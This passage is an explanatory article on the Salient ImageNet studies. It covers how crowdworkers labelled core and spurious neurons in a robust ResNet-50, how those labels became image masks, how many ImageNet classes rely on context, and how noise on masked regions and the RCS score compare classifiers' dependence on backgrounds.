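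Annotators were right in 63.02% of cases with the simplified layer and 35.61% with the original layer, against 33.33% for guessing. Both versions of the network have the same neurons, so the gap comes from which ones the last layer uses and how much each contributes. Five neurons give people a fair idea of what the network will do when the last layer uses 20 or 30, but almost none when it uses 2,048.

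Singla and Feizi used a robust network with its original, unsimplified layer. They chose the five neurons with the largest average contributions to the class score, which should explain more of a prediction than five random neurons would. But when Wong and colleagues restricted a robust ResNet-50 to the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class, its accuracy fell from 61.23% to 28.99%. That test ranked neurons by weight rather than average contribution and kept ten instead of five, but it still seems unlikely that five neurons account for most of what the network does with a typical class. The workers may have read each neuron correctly and still have seen only part of the reason for a prediction.

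### Replacing the workers with software

Wang and colleagues outline two ways the method could work without human workers. They present neither as a tested alternative and do not report how often either would agree with the workers.

The first keeps the neurons but replaces the worker's judgement with a measurement. A segmentation model, which outlines the object named in a phrase, would trace the class object in each photograph. A program would then measure how much of the heatmap's strongest region lies inside the outline, and would label the neuron spurious if most of the region lies outside.

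The published votes suggest where this would work. For "seat belt" in Salient Imagenet, all five workers said the red was on people's faces or something else other than the belt, and a program would probably find the same. A trash can's labels are inside its outline, so the program would count them as core, as the majority did. For the same reason, it would count graffiti on a freight car as core, against the researchers' instructions.

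Small objects are harder to judge. If a bird fills about one block of the heatmap's 7 by 7 grid, enlarging the grid spreads the red into the surrounding blocks, so most of the red could fall outside the bird even when the neuron detects only the bird. People can allow for this. One worker noted that the red region for the crayfish overlapped slightly with the background, but still chose the main object. A program would need a threshold that depended on the object's size, and classes such as "lakeshore", which name a whole scene, have no obvious outline for it to use.

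The second proposal uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to score how well a phrase fits a picture. A researcher would list possible cues, such as "water" for the otter, and sort the otter photographs by how well they fit each phrase. If a classifier did no better on the photographs that fit best than on those that fit worst, the researcher would drop the cue.

This replaces both the neurons and the workers, but it brings back the need to guess the cues in advance, which the neurons were meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues point out that a long list of bad guesses does little harm, because sorting by a phrase takes almost no effort. But the accuracy test cannot separate core features from spurious ones. A classifier may do better on otter photographs that fit the word "whiskers", perhaps because they are close-ups, and somebody still has to decide that whiskers are part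 of an otter and water is not. *SpurLens* uses GPT-4 for that decision, but GPT-4 judges named objects rather than what a neuron responds to.

The workers' labels would be a convenient test for either proposal, but simple agreement would be a misleading score, because a program that labelled every neuron as core would agree with the workers on about 87% of the 5,000 pairs. A fairer test would measure how many of the spurious labels the program recovers. It would also treat unanimous votes separately from three-to-two votes, where the program could disagree with the label and be right.

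Wang and colleagues prefer to keep people involved, because a person who sees the cues can decide which ones a model's performance should not depend on. That argument fits practitioners examining their own models better than it fits the ImageNet studies, in which anonymous workers judged where a red patch was. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with a suitable display, a person needs at most 30 to 40 seconds per class, or about ten hours for all of ImageNet. Automation would therefore save little time on a single audit of this size, but it would save more for somebody examining many networks or more than five neurons per class.

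## How did labels on neurons become masks on images?

The Maryland group knew from the workers' votes, for example, that a certain neuron detects water in otter photographs and that the water is spurious. To find out whether a classifier relies on the water, they also had to locate it in many otter photographs, so that they could alter it without changing the otter. Paying people to outline the water in every photograph would have brought back the expense that the method was meant to avoid, so Singla and Feizi used the neuron instead. They assumed that if it responds to water in the five photographs that workers saw, it also responds to water in the other otter photographs that activate it strongly, and that its activation map shows where the water is.

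### From a neuron's response to a mask

A mask is the neural activation map that the heatmap shows in colour. Singla and Feizi call it a soft mask because it has no sharp outline. Its values lie between 0 and 1 and decrease away from the places where the neuron responds most. When researchers add noise to the masked region, a pixel with a value of 0.5 receives half as much noise as a pixel with a value of 1.

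If workers labelled the neuron core for the class, its map is a core mask. Otherwise it is a spurious mask. An image can have several core masks, and the researchers merge them by taking the highest value at each pixel p:

c(p) = max of m_j(p) over the core neurons j

Here m_j is the mask from neuron j. If a pixel on an otter's nose has a value of 0.9 in the mask from a face neuron and 0.3 in the mask from a fur neuron, its merged value is 0.9. Salient Imagenet's data-loading code merges the masks automatically.

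Singla and colleagues computed the masks after shrinking each photograph and cropping it to a central square, the usual preparation for testing a classifier on ImageNet, so the parts outside that square have no mask.

Each image's mask is rescaled separately, so every mask has a peak, even if the pattern is missing. Suppose the highest value in the water neuron's grid is 8 for a swimming otter and 0.2 for an otter asleep on a log. Both masks reach 1, but the mask for the sleeping otter marks whatever looked faintly like water, perhaps a patch of shiny bark. Masks are therefore only useful for images that activate the neuron strongly, and the researchers had to decide how far down the ranking they could go.

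### Checking the 65 strongest images

For each class-feature pair, Singla and Feizi ranked the training photographs of the class by the neuron's activation and kept the top 65, about 5% of the class. They had chosen the five photographs shown to workers by the robust model's prediction, but they chose these 65 by ImageNet's label. A beaver that the model mistook for an otter could therefore be among the five for the otter class but not among the 65.

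They then ran another Mechanical Turk study to check that the neuron marks the same thing throughout the 65 photographs. Workers saw two panels of photographs with heatmaps, one with the five that activated the neuron most and the other with the five that activated it least. They could answer that the heatmaps in the two panels focused on the same thing, that they focused on different things, or that one of the panels was unclear. Five workers judged each pair, which passed if a majority answered "same". Of the 160 pairs with a spurious label, 152 (95%) passed.

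If the neuron marks the same thing at both ends of the ranking, it probably does so in the 55 photographs in between, which the workers did not see. This inference is reasonable because the weakest responses are the most likely to mark something else. But 95% is the share of pairs that passed, not the share of masks that are correct. The study also left out the 1,000 pairs that workers had labelled core, which supplied most of the masks in the first dataset.

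In this step workers compared heatmaps and did not reconsider the label. The ibex neuron could pass if its heatmaps always covered both the animal and the mountain, but that would not make its label any more certain. Singla and Feizi also say in their main text that workers compared visual attributes, but in the appendix that workers compared objects. A neuron whose heatmaps move from an otter's face to its tail would pass if the question was about objects and might fail if it was about attributes. The difference matters little for the masks, because the face and the tail are both core.

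### Checking the 260 strongest images

When Singla and colleagues extended the labels to all 1,000 classes, they ran a more demanding check on all 5,000 pairs, core and spurious. They took the top 260 photographs for each pair, about 20% of the class. From these they picked the five with the lowest activations and ten others at random, then sorted the fifteen by activation into three panels of five. Workers judged whether each heatmap looked different from at least three others in its panel, and then whether the three panels focused on the same thing. Five workers again judged each pair.

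Singla and colleagues expected most pairs to pass, because a network should only learn to associate a pattern with a class if many photographs of that class contain it. The results were:

| Label | Pairs | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4,370 | 4,216 | 96.48% |
| Spurious | 630 | 547 | 86.83% |
| All | 5,000 | 4,763 | 95.26% |

Singla and colleagues give two versions of the rule for passing. Their main text says a pair passed if a majority of workers answered "same" to both questions. Their appendix says at least four of the five workers had to answer "same" about the panels, and no more than one could call the individual heatmaps different. Wang and colleagues also give the four-of-five rule. Both papers report that 4,763 pairs passed, so presumably only one rule was used. It was probably the stricter one, since it appears in both papers and is described in more detail.

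The choice of rule affects how strong the evidence is. If all pairs were equally clear and workers judged independently, then for 95% of pairs to pass on the panel question alone, each worker would have to answer "same" about 81% of the time under the majority rule and about 92% of the time under the four-of-five rule. Mixing heatmaps from two different neurons into some of the tasks would have shown how often workers answer "same" when the heatmaps don't match, but neither paper describes such a control.

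Ten random photographs are enough to reveal a neuron that often marks the wrong thing, but they can miss one that does so only occasionally. If 26 of the 260 masks were wrong, and none were for the five weakest images, a random ten would miss all 26 about a third of the time. A worker who saw one odd heatmap might still answer that the panels matched.

The check on 260 images also tests the original label less directly. Workers saw only ten of the 255 strongest photographs, so the five used to label the neuron were usually not among them. The result therefore supports the claim that the neuron marks the same thing across the 260 photographs, but not that the original workers labelled that thing. The check on 65 images allowed at least a rough comparison with the original label, because one of its panels showed the five strongest photographs, but it covered only the 160 spurious pairs from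 the first round.

### Why did spurious features fail more often?

About 13% of spurious pairs failed the check on 260 images, compared with 3.5% of core pairs. One likely reason is that parts of an object appear in most photographs of it, while a spurious cue may appear in only some. Suppose 150 of the 1,300 otter photographs show water. The 65 that activate a water neuron most will probably all show water, but at least 110 of the top 260 will not. In those photographs the neuron responds most strongly to something else, and the mask still peaks at 1 because it is rescaled.

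The pass rates of 95% at 65 images and 87% at 260 fit this explanation, but the two studies used different classes and procedures, so the gap may have other causes too.

To deal with this, Singla and Feizi had suggested trying different cut-offs for the number of images, comparing the five strongest and five weakest images each time, until both sets show the same pattern. Neither study did this pair by pair. A single cut-off for every pair is simpler, but it includes too many images for rare cues and too few for common ones. Fur, for example, could probably supply good masks for many more than 260 otters.

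### How many masks are there, and how many did the checks cover?

The published sizes of these datasets range from about 50,000 to more than six million. Some count images and others count masks, and they cover different depths of the ranking. In the table, 75,400 is the product of published figures, and "checked" means that workers saw a sample from the range that contains the masks.

| Collection | Images | Masks | Checked? |
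|---|---|---|---|
| Salient ImageNet: top 65 images for each of 1,160 pairs | 52,521 | 75,400 | Spurious masks at first, core masks in the later study |
| Salient ImageNet-1M, test set: top 65 for each of 5,000 pairs | 226,946 | 325,000 | Yes |
| Salient ImageNet-1M, training set: all the remaining images | 1,054,221 | Five per image | Only masks in the top 260 for their pair |
| Core masks in the top 260, for pairs that passed | 565,950 | 1,096,160 | Yes |
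| All masks on the project's website | 1,281,167 | 6,405,835 | About a fifth |

There are more masks than images because one image can rank highly for several neurons. A close-up of an otter may be in the top 65 for both a whiskers neuron and a fur neuron. The "1M" in the name refers to the 1,096,160 core masks that Singla and colleagues count as validated, which is 260 for each of the 4,216 core pairs that passed.

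The test and training sets together make up ImageNet's original training set of 1,281,167 images, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier has already been trained on the "test" images. They are new only to a model trained on just the other 1,054,221. Singla and colleagues built the test set from all 5,000 pairs, including the 237 that failed the check. Some of those pairs may be fine within the top 65, but the check on 260 images can't show which.

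Salient Imagenet has five masks for each of its 1,281,167 images, one for each neuron that workers labelled for the image's class, or 6,405,835 in total. The top 260 images for each of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs account for 1.3 million of these masks. Workers saw fifteen per pair, about 6% of the 1.3 million, and none of the other 5.1 million. Wang and colleagues warn that masks for the remaining 80% of a class's images may not be reliable, and their own figure of 325,000 masks corresponds to the top 65 images per pair. Singla and colleagues give a similar warning and note that users can set their own cut-off, but used core masks from the whole ranking to train new models, accepting noisier masks in return for many more images.

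### Masks that miss part of the object or overlap

Even masks that passed show only roughly where a pattern is, because the workers judged whether heatmaps focused on the same thing, not whether they covered all of it. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that a mask may not cover its pattern completely. The gaps are larger for whole objects. If a class's core neurons respond only to an otter's face and paws, no mask covers its back, even if each neuron detects its own pattern accurately.

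Singla and colleagues found that core masks often left part of the object uncovered even after merging, so they widened the merged masks before their noise tests. Wang and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they used the masks to crop photographs around the labelled object. They averaged the core masks, kept only the pixels with values above 0.9, and drew a box around those pixels. Because this high threshold keeps only a small region, they enlarged the box by 20% in each direction. They suggest that a segmentation model could supply better masks for cropping.

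These gaps can make a classifier appear to depend on context more than it does. If researchers count everything outside the core mask as context, they include the otter's back, and wrongly conclude that a model that recognises otters by their backs relies on the river.

Core and spurious masks can also overlap. Each neuron's grid is so coarse that a single block at the waterline can contain both fur and water, and both neurons may respond to it. Singla and colleagues show a photograph whose spurious mask focuses on the background but also covers much of the object. Noise in that region would damage both the object and the background, so a drop in accuracy could come from either.

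The group later avoided the problem in two ways. For their overall scores, Singla and colleagues stopped using the spurious masks and treated everything outside the widened core mask as non-core. Wang and colleagues kept the spurious masks for tests of individual features, but first removed any part that overlapped with the merged core mask. Both solutions need a core mask, which some classes lack because workers labelled all five neurons for those classes as spurious.

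## How many ImageNet classes rely on context, according to the labels?

Across the two rounds of labelling, which Singla and colleagues combined in 2022, workers labelled 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs (12.6%) spurious. These pairs belong to 357 classes. For the other 643 classes, workers labelled all five neurons core. For 15 of the 357, they labelled all five spurious, so these classes have no core mask. Three of the 15 came from the first round, which Singla and Feizi published in 2021: space bar, miniskirt and seat belt.

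Singla and Feizi took these three classes as a warning that a model can be accurate on a benchmark "for all the wrong reasons". The space bar is a weak example, because an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 59% of the training images for that class. The hippopotamus is a better example, because the same network correctly labelled 97.8% of the hippopotamus training images, and the robust network's most important neuron for the class, neuron 925, appears to detect water.

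### Did the first 232 classes exaggerate the problem?

Singla and Feizi chose the first 232 classes because classifiers were either very good or very bad at them, so these classes might have relied on context more than most. The other 768 classes provide a check on this. In the table, the last two figures for the 768 classes are the totals minus the first round's counts.

| | First 232 classes | Other 768 classes | All 1,000 classes |
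|---|---|---|---|
| Class-feature pairs | 1,160 | 3,840 | 5,000 |
| Pairs labelled spurious | 160 (13.8%) | 468 (12.2%) | 630 (12.6%) |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 (40.1%) | 264 (34.4%) | 357 (35.7%) |
| Classes with all five spurious | 3 (1.3%) | 12 (1.6%) | 15 (1.5%) |

The first round slightly overstated the problem. Applying its rates to all of ImageNet would have predicted about 690 spurious pairs and 401 affected classes. A random sample of 232 classes would include at least 93 affected ones about one time in fifteen, so the gap could be due to chance. Different groups of workers also labelled the two sets of classes, which may explain part of the gap.

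The 232 classes mix the most accurate with the least accurate, so if those two groups differed from the average in opposite directions, the differences would partly cancel in this comparison. Singla and Feizi show spurious features in both groups. Workers found one for "admiral" (a butterfly), where an ordinary ResNet-50 was right on 99.8% of the training images, and one for "projectile", where it was right on 53.5%.

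The published counts from the two rounds don't quite match the published totals. The rounds have 160 and 468 spurious pairs, which add up to 628, but the published total is 630. They have 1,000 and 3,372 core pairs, which add up to 4,372, but the published total is 4,370. Two pairs are therefore core in the separate counts and spurious in the combined one. Singla and colleagues also report 324 classes with both a core and a spurious feature, although 357 minus 15 is 342. The two pairs are too few to matter for any percentage here, but the class counts for the 768 could be off by one or two.

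### Spurious features cluster in some classes

At least one spurious label appears in 357 classes, and 15 classes have five. If the 630 spurious labels had fallen at random among the 5,000 pairs, about 490 classes would have had at least one, and the chance of any class having five would have been about 3%. Context therefore matters a lot for some classes and little for others, at least among the neurons that workers saw.

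Careless votes would scatter across classes, so they cannot explain 15 classes with five spurious features each. Systematic mistakes, however, could still cluster in particular classes. For example, a seat belt is thin and usually lies across a person, so a coarse heatmap may cover the person even when the neuron detects the belt. Workers could then misread all five of the seat belt class's neurons in the same way.

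Most of the 357 classes with spurious features have only one or two. The 15 extreme classes account for 75 of the 630 labels, which leaves 555 for the other 342 classes, an average of 1.6 each. At least 129 of those 342 have exactly one, so each of them is counted among the 357 because of a single majority vote.

### Ranks, backgrounds and other objects

In the first round, each of the five importance ranks had at least 19 spurious features, with more at ranks four and five. Each class has one neuron at each rank, so the most important neuron was spurious for at least 19 of the 232 classes, including bullet train, jellyfish, band aid and dock.

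Spurious features are more common at the lower ranks, but most neurons there still respond to the object. If each of the top three ranks had at least 19 of the 160 spurious features, ranks four and five had at most 103 between them, or 22% of their 464 neurons. This pattern is expected because the importance ranking favours whatever is common in a class.

Spurious features can be background scenery or separate foreground objects. Singla and colleagues illustrate 23 background features and 20 foreground features. They chose these as examples, so the proportions are not evidence about ImageNet as a whole. Of the background features, 14 belong to animals, such as the loggerhead turtle, the beaver and the three-toed sloth. Only three of the foreground features do. The rest belong mainly to things people make or use, such as a crock pot, a padlock, a rubber eraser and a matchstick. This fits the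 way people take photographs, since a picture of a wild animal usually shows its habitat and a picture of a pot usually shows its contents.

Wang and colleagues report that objects that occur together are among the most common types of spurious cue, such as the metal body of a car for the class "car wheel". But the boundary between such objects and the background is loose. The instructions to workers gave a flower behind a bee as an example of background, but Singla and colleagues list the flower neuron, 595, among the foreground features for "bee". Singla and colleagues also place neuron 1556 in the background for the damselfly, whereas Singla and Feizi place it in the foreground for the jacamar, a tropical bird.

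### Why do so many classes share the same neurons?

Five neurons for each of 1,000 classes makes 5,000 class-neuron pairs. There are only 2,048 neurons, so each must appear in at least 2.4 classes on average. Some of this sharing makes sense. Neuron 1986 is spurious for both "lighter" and "matchstick", where it presumably detects the flame. Neuron 895 is spurious for "wok", "soup bowl" and "crock pot", and probably responds to food.

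Singla and Feizi used shared neurons to look for pairs of classes that a network might confuse. They identified tree branches as a confusing attribute for the titi monkey and the junco, a bird. Few people would mix up the two animals, so a list of visually similar classes would probably not include them.

Of the 630 spurious features, 63.8% are core for another class, which is about 402 if Wang and colleagues counted pairs. This is less surprising than their word "staggering" suggests, because there are only 2,048 neurons. If the 4,370 core pairs had fallen among them at random, about 88% of neurons would have been core for at least one class. The real distribution is surely uneven, so 88% is only a rough benchmark, but it shows that a high rate of overlap needs no special explanation.

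The figure is still useful as a description of ImageNet. For roughly two thirds of the spurious features, the network could have learned the pattern to recognise another class, then also given it weight in a class where it only appears alongside the object. The remaining third probably includes things for which ImageNet has no class, such as the human hands that appear with rhinoceros beetles.

Some of the overlap may also come from inconsistent labels. All five workers called neuron 1127 core for the bison, though two had doubts. Singla and colleagues list the same neuron as a background feature for the water buffalo. It should be core for both animals if it detects brown hide, and spurious for both if it detects grassland. Unless it responds to different things in the two classes, one of the labels is wrong, and the pair would still count towards the 63.8%.

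### What the percentages measure

The 12.6% is the share of the five most important neurons per class, in one robust ResNet-50, that workers judged to respond to something outside the object. It does not mean that 12.6% of the network's predictions depend on context, or that 35.7% of ImageNet's classes would be misclassified without it. Measuring how much a model's accuracy depends on these features requires separate experiments.

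The count also gives all five neurons equal weight, although they contribute different amounts to the class score. Suppose a class's five neurons add 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to its average score, and only the last is spurious. One neuron in five is then spurious, but it supplies less than 7% of their combined contribution. Since spurious features were more common at ranks four and five in the first round, their share of the score is probably smaller than their share of the neurons.

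The counts also don't reflect how consistently a context accompanies its object. Water is spurious for an otter and the body of a car is spurious for a car wheel, and the two count equally because both are outside the object. But otters leave the water, while a wheel in use is nearly always attached to a car, so a classifier that relies on the water is more likely to encounter a case where the cue is missing.

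For classes that name a place, it can be unclear what counts as outside the object. Workers found spurious features for "geyser", "lakeside", "promontory" and "sandbar", but whether the sea is part of a promontory, for example, is largely a matter of convention.

#### Choices that lower the count

Looking at only five neurons per class makes the number of affected classes too low, because more neurons can add classes but never remove any. The percentage of spurious pairs would rise only if the additional neurons were spurious more often than the first five, and the rank pattern suggests that they might be.

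Wang and colleagues say that their method does not detect all spurious features. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, they inspected 15 neurons per class instead of five and identified at least one spurious feature for every class of gender and race. UTKFace has far fewer classes than ImageNet, but the result shows how much the number of classes found to have spurious features can depend on how many neurons are inspected.

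The method also undercounts classes that rely on context because it misses cues that have no location in the image or that many neurons each detect weakly. Audits that use other methods can show how much the labels missed.

#### Choices that may raise it

Two of the form's three answers led to the label "spurious", so a worker who could not read a heatmap and picked at random would choose a spurious answer two times in three. Five such workers would label the pair spurious 79% of the time. Real workers may have favoured "core" when in doubt, as the two hesitant ones did with the bison, but the form itself biases the labels of unclear neurons towards "spurious".

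The later check on 260 images gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it let workers say that a panel was unclear. Of the 4,763 pairs that passed, 547 (11.5%) were spurious, so leaving out every pair that failed lowers the spurious share by only about one percentage point.

Ordinary mistakes affect the class count more, since a class has five chances to acquire a wrong label. Even if ImageNet had no spurious features, independent mistakes by workers who each err 10% of the time would leave about 4% of classes with a feature wrongly labelled spurious. With a 20% chance of error, the figure would be about 26%. The clustering makes it unlikely that error on that scale produced most of the labels, but the possibility of error is a reason to trust the 12.6% more than the 35.7%.

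Using a robust network may also raise the count. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training increases a model's reliance on spurious features, and they accept that their network may overlook core features in favour of spurious ones. They consider this acceptable because they aim to detect spurious features. That is a good reason to use the network to find such features, but a weaker reason to use its percentages to estimate how common they are in other classifiers.

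## What happens to accuracy when the labelled regions are corrupted?

The workers labelled neurons in a robust network that few people would deploy. To test whether ordinary classifiers use the same patterns, Singla and Feizi corrupted the labelled regions of photographs and measured how far accuracy fell. If corrupting the water around a duck lowers a classifier's accuracy, that is evidence that the classifier uses the water.

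### Adding noise through a mask

Singla and Feizi added random noise to an image x through a mask m:

x + σ · (z × m)

z holds a separate random number for each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplication by m is done pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Most tests used σ = 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a value where the mask is 1 typically shifts by about a quarter of the full range.

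Noise of this strength makes a region grainy but recognisable, so Singla and Feizi expected a good classifier to keep its predictions. They used noise instead of blacking out the region because ImageNet classifiers haven't trained on images with black patches, so an error might come from the unfamiliar patch rather than the missing cue. Noise also does less harm when a mask is inaccurate, since it doesn't erase what the mask covers by mistake.

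They tested each class-feature pair on the 65 photographs that activated the feature most strongly, so one photograph changes the accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The classifier was a standard ResNet-50 whose training data included these photographs.

### Drakes and water

ResNet-50 correctly labels about 95% of the training images for "drake", a male duck. Workers had labelled three of the class's five neurons core, including one for the bird's head, and two spurious, including one for water. Noise had very different effects on the two kinds of region:

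| Neuron | Label | Drop at σ = 0.25 (points) | Size of the noise | Drop with core noise enlarged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 736 | Core | 0.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| 1113 | Core | 1.5 | 36.6 | 16.9 |
| 1339 | Core | 4.6 | 32.9 | 16.9 |
| 925 | Spurious | 41.5 | 47.5 | – |
| 341 | Spurious | 46.2 | 55.2 | – |

At σ = 0.25, ResNet-50 correctly classified at least 27 fewer of the 65 photographs with noise on either spurious region, and at most three fewer with noise on any core region.

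The comparison is not quite fair, because the spurious masks cover more of the image and so receive more noise (the fourth column gives its average l2 norm). Singla and Feizi corrected for this by raising σ for the core regions to 0.45 or 0.55, which brought the noise norm there to between 54 and 61. Corrupting the core regions then affected accuracy more, as the last column shows, but still much less than corrupting the spurious ones.

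The drake is one of 34 classes, out of the 93 with a spurious label, in which noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is loose because it compares the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core feature, so a class could qualify even if noise on another core feature lowered accuracy the most. The drake also passes a stricter test, because noise on either of its spurious features lowered accuracy more than noise on any of its core features.

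Singla and Feizi show 15 of the 34 classes in detail and report similar trends when the noise is of similar size, but their figures vary more between classes than this summary suggests. With matched noise, corrupting the spurious region still reduced accuracy more than corrupting the core region in 11 of the 15 classes, but the gap was 20 points or more in only seven. In the other four, corrupting the core region reduced accuracy more. For the house finch, noise on the core region lowered accuracy by 60.0 points, compared with 24.6 for noise on the spurious region. The difference was also clear for two other birds, the coucal and the jacamar, but for the bulbul it was a single photograph.

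However, matching the size of the noise introduces its own bias. A core mask is usually small, so the same total amount of noise damages each of its pixels more severely. Because both comparisons are biased, a class convincingly shows reliance on context only if the reliance appears in both, as it does for the drake.

#### A spurious label does not predict the size of the drop

Workers labelled neuron 925, which seems to detect water, as spurious for five animals. Adding noise to the neuron's region lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.5 points for the drake and 27.7 for the hippopotamus, but by 4.6 for the black swan and 3.1 each for the American coot and the red-breasted merganser. All five animals usually appear with water, so the labels may all be correct, but ResNet-50 seems to depend on the water only for the drake and the hippopotamus.

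The importance ranking is also a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. The most important neuron for "bullet train" is spurious, yet adding noise to its region caused the network to misclassify only one more photograph out of 65. Adding noise to the region of the fifth most important neuron for "sandbar" lowered accuracy by 60 points. Singla and Feizi calculated importance in the robust network, but the noise test measures an ordinary network, so there is no reason to expect the two to agree closely.

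### Why the first overall scores were misleading

Singla and Feizi also wanted one pair of scores for a whole classifier. To get them, they merged the masks for each image and defined two accuracies:

- Core accuracy is accuracy with noise on the spurious regions, when the classifier has to manage with the core features.
- Spurious accuracy is accuracy with noise on the core regions, when it has to manage with everything else.

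A classifier that recognises objects properly should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. Singla and Feizi tested four ordinary networks (ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7) at several noise strengths and found that accuracy dropped by similar amounts whichever kind of region was corrupted. They concluded that trained models do not distinguish between core and spurious regions.

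They also found that classes with the same accuracy on clean images could respond differently to corruption. The triumphal arch and the ostrich both had 100% accuracy on clean images, but at σ = 2, eight times the usual strength, core accuracy was still about 40% for the arch and almost zero for the ostrich.

In 2022, Singla and colleagues identified several problems with these scores. Core accuracy was measured only on images with a spurious mask, and spurious accuracy only on images with a core mask, so the two scores came from different images and classes. In ImageNet, 357 classes could contribute to core accuracy and 985 to spurious accuracy. The spurious masks were also less reliable than the core masks, and the two kinds of mask could overlap.

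They therefore calculated both scores on the same images, those with at least one core mask, and used only the widened core mask and the area outside it. The widening operation, dilation, replaces each pixel's value with the highest value in a small square around it:

dil(m) at (p, q) = max of m at (p + u, q + v), for u and v from −2 to 2

Each pass of widening the mask spreads high values by two pixels in every direction. Singla and colleagues used 15 passes, or 30 pixels, which is almost the width of one block in the 7 by 7 grid underlying the masks. If c̃ is the widened mask, the test for core accuracy weights the added noise by 1 − c̃, and the test for spurious accuracy weights it by c̃.

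The new scoring changed the result for the same networks. Noise outside the core region lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.75 points, while noise on the core region lowered it by 34.64 points. For EfficientNet-B4, noise on the core region lowered accuracy by 4.85 points, while noise outside it raised accuracy by 3.98 points, perhaps by obscuring other objects. All 42 models in the new study had higher core accuracy than spurious accuracy. The earlier conclusion that models don't distinguish between the two kinds of region therefore probably resulted from the earlier scoring.

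The new masks are still approximate. Thirty extra pixels around a duck take in some of the water, so the test can credit the duck with accuracy that came from the water. Where the widened mask still misses the duck's tail, the test can credit the duck with too little. The new scores also leave out the 15 classes for which workers labelled all five neurons spurious, which may be the classes that depend on context most. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) collected separate object masks for 15 classes with very strong spurious cues, quite possibly the same ones. They found that classifiers relied far more on spurious features in these classes than in an easier set, and that the objects were smaller and less central in the photographs.

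### Relative core sensitivity

Some models withstand noise much better than others wherever it falls. Their core and spurious accuracies are both high, and the gap between them is small whether or not they use context. To allow for this, Singla and colleagues divided the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise. This is relative core sensitivity, or RCS:

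RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a))

where a is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator follows from the fact that no accuracy can exceed 1 or fall below 0. If a is at least 0.5, the gap is widest when core accuracy is 1, which makes spurious accuracy 2a − 1 and the gap 2(1 − a). If a is below 0.5, the gap is widest when spurious accuracy is 0, which makes it 2a.

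For ResNet-50, core accuracy is 84.47% and spurious accuracy is 57.59%:

1. The gap is 0.8447 − 0.5759 = 0.2688.
2. The average is 0.7103, so the largest possible gap is 2 × (1 − 0.7103) = 0.5794.
3. RCS is 0.2688 / 0.5794 = 0.46.

An RCS of 1 would mean the model's accuracy under noise depended on the core region as much as possible, and an RCS of 0 would mean noise in the core and spurious regions reduced accuracy equally.

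The formula comes from Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), who used it in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* to compare the effects of noise on the foreground and on the background. They built a dataset called RIVAL10 from about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, each made from two ImageNet classes. For every photograph, they collected outlines of the whole object and of any of 18 attributes that appeared. They did the study because some accurate models lost more accuracy from noise on the background than from noise on the object.

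RIVAL10's outlines don't depend on a neuron or a heatmap, unlike the regions Singla and colleagues used. But Moayeri and colleagues had to retrain the models for RIVAL10's ten classes before testing them, which may change the features the models use. A model that only has to tell a bird from a truck can ignore details it would need to tell one duck from another. Singla and colleagues could test models without retraining them, on about 227,000 images from 985 classes, compared with roughly 5,000 images in the RIVAL10 tests.

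### Which models depend more on context?

Most of the 42 models were convolutional networks or transformers. Convolutional networks, such as ResNets, scan an image with small filters, while transformers cut it into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, so by this measure the transformers depended more on context.

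Zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest scores, at 0.12 and 0.14. A zero-shot model is not trained on ImageNet's labels and chooses the class whose caption best fits the image. Singla and colleagues suggest that the text might introduce further spurious associations, but they did not test this. CLIP versions of ResNet averaged 0.25.

Standard accuracy did not predict these differences. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on clean images but more than nine points apart in core accuracy.

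| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Robust ResNet-50, limit 1 | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 |
| Robust ResNet-50, limit 3 | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| ConViT-B/16 (transformer) | 94.8% | 93.8% | 91.1% | 0.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer, zero-shot) | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |
| ViT-T/16 (transformer) | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 |

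Singla and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The table shows that this drop depends on the limit set on the size of the alterations during training. With a limit of 1, ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18 both had slightly higher RCS than their ordinary versions. The whole drop came from the models with a limit of 3, which is also the limit used for the network that supplied the neurons and masks.

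ViT-T/16 shows a weakness in the RCS formula. It lost 24 points of accuracy from noise outside the core region, more than any other model, yet it has the fourth-highest RCS of the 42. Its accuracy under noise was so low that the largest possible gap was small, and dividing by it gave a high score.

The formula also assumes that any model could reach 100% core accuracy, which is unrealistic for a CLIP model that gets only 73% of clean images right. One check on this is the share of the accuracy lost in the two tests that came from noise outside the core region. Summed over the ordinary supervised models, this share was about 10% for convolutional networks and 26% for transformers. For the zero-shot CLIP transformers it was 30%. The groups therefore rank in the same order without the RCS formula.

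Measured by points lost, though, transformers can look less dependent on context. Singla and colleagues also added noise to single spurious regions. Noise on the background of a three-toed sloth lowered accuracy by 64.6 points for ResNet-50 and only 4.6 for ViT-B/32, an ordinary transformer. ViT-B/32 lost fewer points than ResNet-50 in at least 21 of the 23 background examples they illustrate, but its RCS is 0.18 because it also loses little from noise on the object. Someone choosing between the two for use with grainy backgrounds would prefer ViT-B/32, whereas RCS measures the balance between object and context within one model.

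### Errors without any noise

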